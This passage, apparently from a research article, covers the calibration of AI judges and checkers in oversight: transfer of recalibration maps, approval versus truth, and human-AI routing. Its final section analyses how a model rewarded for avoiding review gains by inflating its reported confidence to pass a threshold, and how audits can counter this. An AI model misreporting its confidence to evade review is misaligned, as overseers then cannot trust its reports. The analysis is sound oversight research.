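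The researchers also measured how well correction maps transfer between subjects. Eight AI judges gave a probability that each answer was right in eight subjects, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. The researchers fitted a map on 24 answers from one subject and tested it on 24 answers from another, in 448 combinations. For comparison, they also fitted a temperature on 16 separate answers from the new subject.

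| Recalibration method | Average change in squared error | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, old subject | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, old subject | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, 16 answers from the new subject | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the right subject were more useful than 24 from the wrong one. But the best method in the table lowered the judges' average squared error only from 0.414 to 0.243, which is slightly better than the 0.25 they would score by reporting 0.5 for every answer. Most of the gain may therefore have come from making poor judges less confident.

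The one frontier judge tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a squared error of 0.232 before scaling. Platt scaling fitted on an old subject raised this by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new subject lowered it by the same amount. An outdated calibration map may therefore harm good judges more than weaker ones.

It is also hard to prove that a map has failed. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that compares average scores with accuracy in the old and new settings. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each setting, it detected only 13% of the maps with a calibration error above 0.1. They recommend using scarce labels to fit a new map instead.

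Changing the prompt can also have a large effect. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for flagging and passing, the models' main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Retraining can change the map even more. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B flagged 16.5% of harmless items in Hu's tests, compared with 85% for the original model, and its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368. Applying the original model's temperature of 9.0 to the new model would turn a reported confidence of 0.95 into 0.58. Damani and colleagues also got very different calibration from the same base model when they trained it with two different rewards. An overseer should therefore treat an updated checker as a new one and collect labels again.

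### Approval is not truth

All these methods assume that the labels are correct. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a type of question, and reviewers approve every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. They then approve 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 of the answers. If a trainer applies a proper loss to the model's confidence and uses the reviewers' decisions as the outcomes, the best report is 0.79, the probability that reviewers approve the answer, rather than the 0.7 probability that the answer is right.

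Checking calibration against the same reviewers can't reveal this error. They approve 79% of the answers reported at 0.79, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. The analyst needs a smaller set of cases with more reliable labels, such as answers that experts have checked carefully. If these show that reviewers approve 30% of wrong answers and all the right ones, the correction is

true probability = (approval probability − 0.3)/0.7,

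which turns 0.79 back into 0.7. An approval probability of 0.95 becomes 0.929, so about 7% of outputs at the threshold are unsafe instead of 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses the same problem for AI judges. Its method estimates from labelled cases how often a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, then uses both rates to correct the judge's overall approval rate. Applying this correction to individual outputs requires assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of output. If reviewers approve every correct output but miss 5% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, an output with a 0.7 probability of being correct has a 0.715 probability of approval when its possible errors are obvious and 0.94 when they are subtle, so no single curve can correct both.

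The uncorrected approval probability is still the right number for deciding which outputs to send to the same reviewers, because the benefit of a review depends on the chance that they reject the output. If missing an unsafe output is 20 times as bad as having to do a review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of rejection is above 1 in 20, which means an approval probability below 0.95. The overseer needs the corrected probability, however, to estimate how many unsafe outputs get through.

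### Handing uncertain cases to people

Sending uncertain cases to people improves accuracy only if people do better on those cases than the model does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, using labels from high-quality raters as the truth. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that matched its majority verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, versus 80.6% for the majority vote of ordinary human raters.

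However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences, which probably inflates the gain slightly. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and evidence, but not its verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping.

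Shi and colleagues found much less benefit in a broader study published in October 2026. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including tests of deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy.

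Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence captured almost none of this potential. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, recalibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

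One reason is that Sonnet's stated confidence separated right and wrong answers only moderately well. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time. Recalibration lowered the ECE for all the datasets combined, but within individual datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. The researchers fitted one routing rule across datasets that may each need a different correction map.

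The tasks also differed from those of Jain and colleagues. Shi and colleagues selected datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and the questions that get low confidence in these datasets may be hard for people too. Before relying on this kind of handover, an overseer should measure both human accuracy and the checker's accuracy at each level of the checker's confidence.

Help from an AI can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. On items Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right 36.7% of the time without help but 20.6% when they saw three answers from the model. On items Sonnet got right, they did better with help. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish cause. If the effect is real, showing reviewers the checker's suggestions would raise the share of unsafe outputs they approve, and any correction based on their earlier error rate would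 be too small.

### When a model gains from its own report

An overseer has good reason to use a fixed checker's confidence as evidence if it has been validated locally. A few dozen recent labels can reveal a large distortion, and random checks of outputs the checker passed can show when the relationship between confidence and accuracy has changed. The overseer has much less reason to rely on a model's confidence in its own outputs when the model's training reward depends on what the overseer does with the reported confidence.

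Suppose the AI system states its own probability that an output is safe and earns 1 point whenever the output is accepted. Outputs reported at 0.95 or more are accepted without review. The rest go to reviewers who approve all the safe outputs and 30% of the unsafe ones. If the true probability is 0.8, an honest report leads to a review and earns 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 points on average, while reporting 0.95 earns 1 point.

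The trainer could subtract the squared error of the report, as Damani and colleagues do. Reporting 0.95 instead of 0.8 then increases the average penalty by 0.15² = 0.0225 points, far less than the 0.14 points gained by avoiding review. The squared error would need a weight above 6.2 for honest reporting to earn more. For an output with a true probability of 0.94, the weight would have to be above 420. No finite weight is enough for every output, because an output just below the threshold needs only a tiny exaggeration to avoid review entirely. A proper reward for confidence therefore stops being proper once the report also brings another benefit.

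Random audits can remove this incentive. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of the outputs that pass, and the model loses 10 points instead of 1 for each one they reject. For an output with a true probability of 0.8, the model then loses 0.14 points on average whether the output passes or goes to review, so the squared-error term alone determines the best report. This assumes that reviewers make the same mistakes in audits as in ordinary reviews. The model would still gain from unsafe outputs that reviewers fail to recognise.

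Confidence reward hacking is a reason to take incentives to avoid review seriously, although the models in those experiments were exploiting a flaw in the reward, not avoiding review. The studies by Hu, Radharapu and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues measured the confidence of fixed models, so they don't show how a model's reports would change if training rewarded it for avoiding review.

An overseer could use a separate checker or a probe that plays no part in the system's training. Either can still become outdated as the system's outputs and activations change during training. If trainers start rewarding the system for high scores from the checker or probe, they again create an incentive to raise the score without making the outputs safer.
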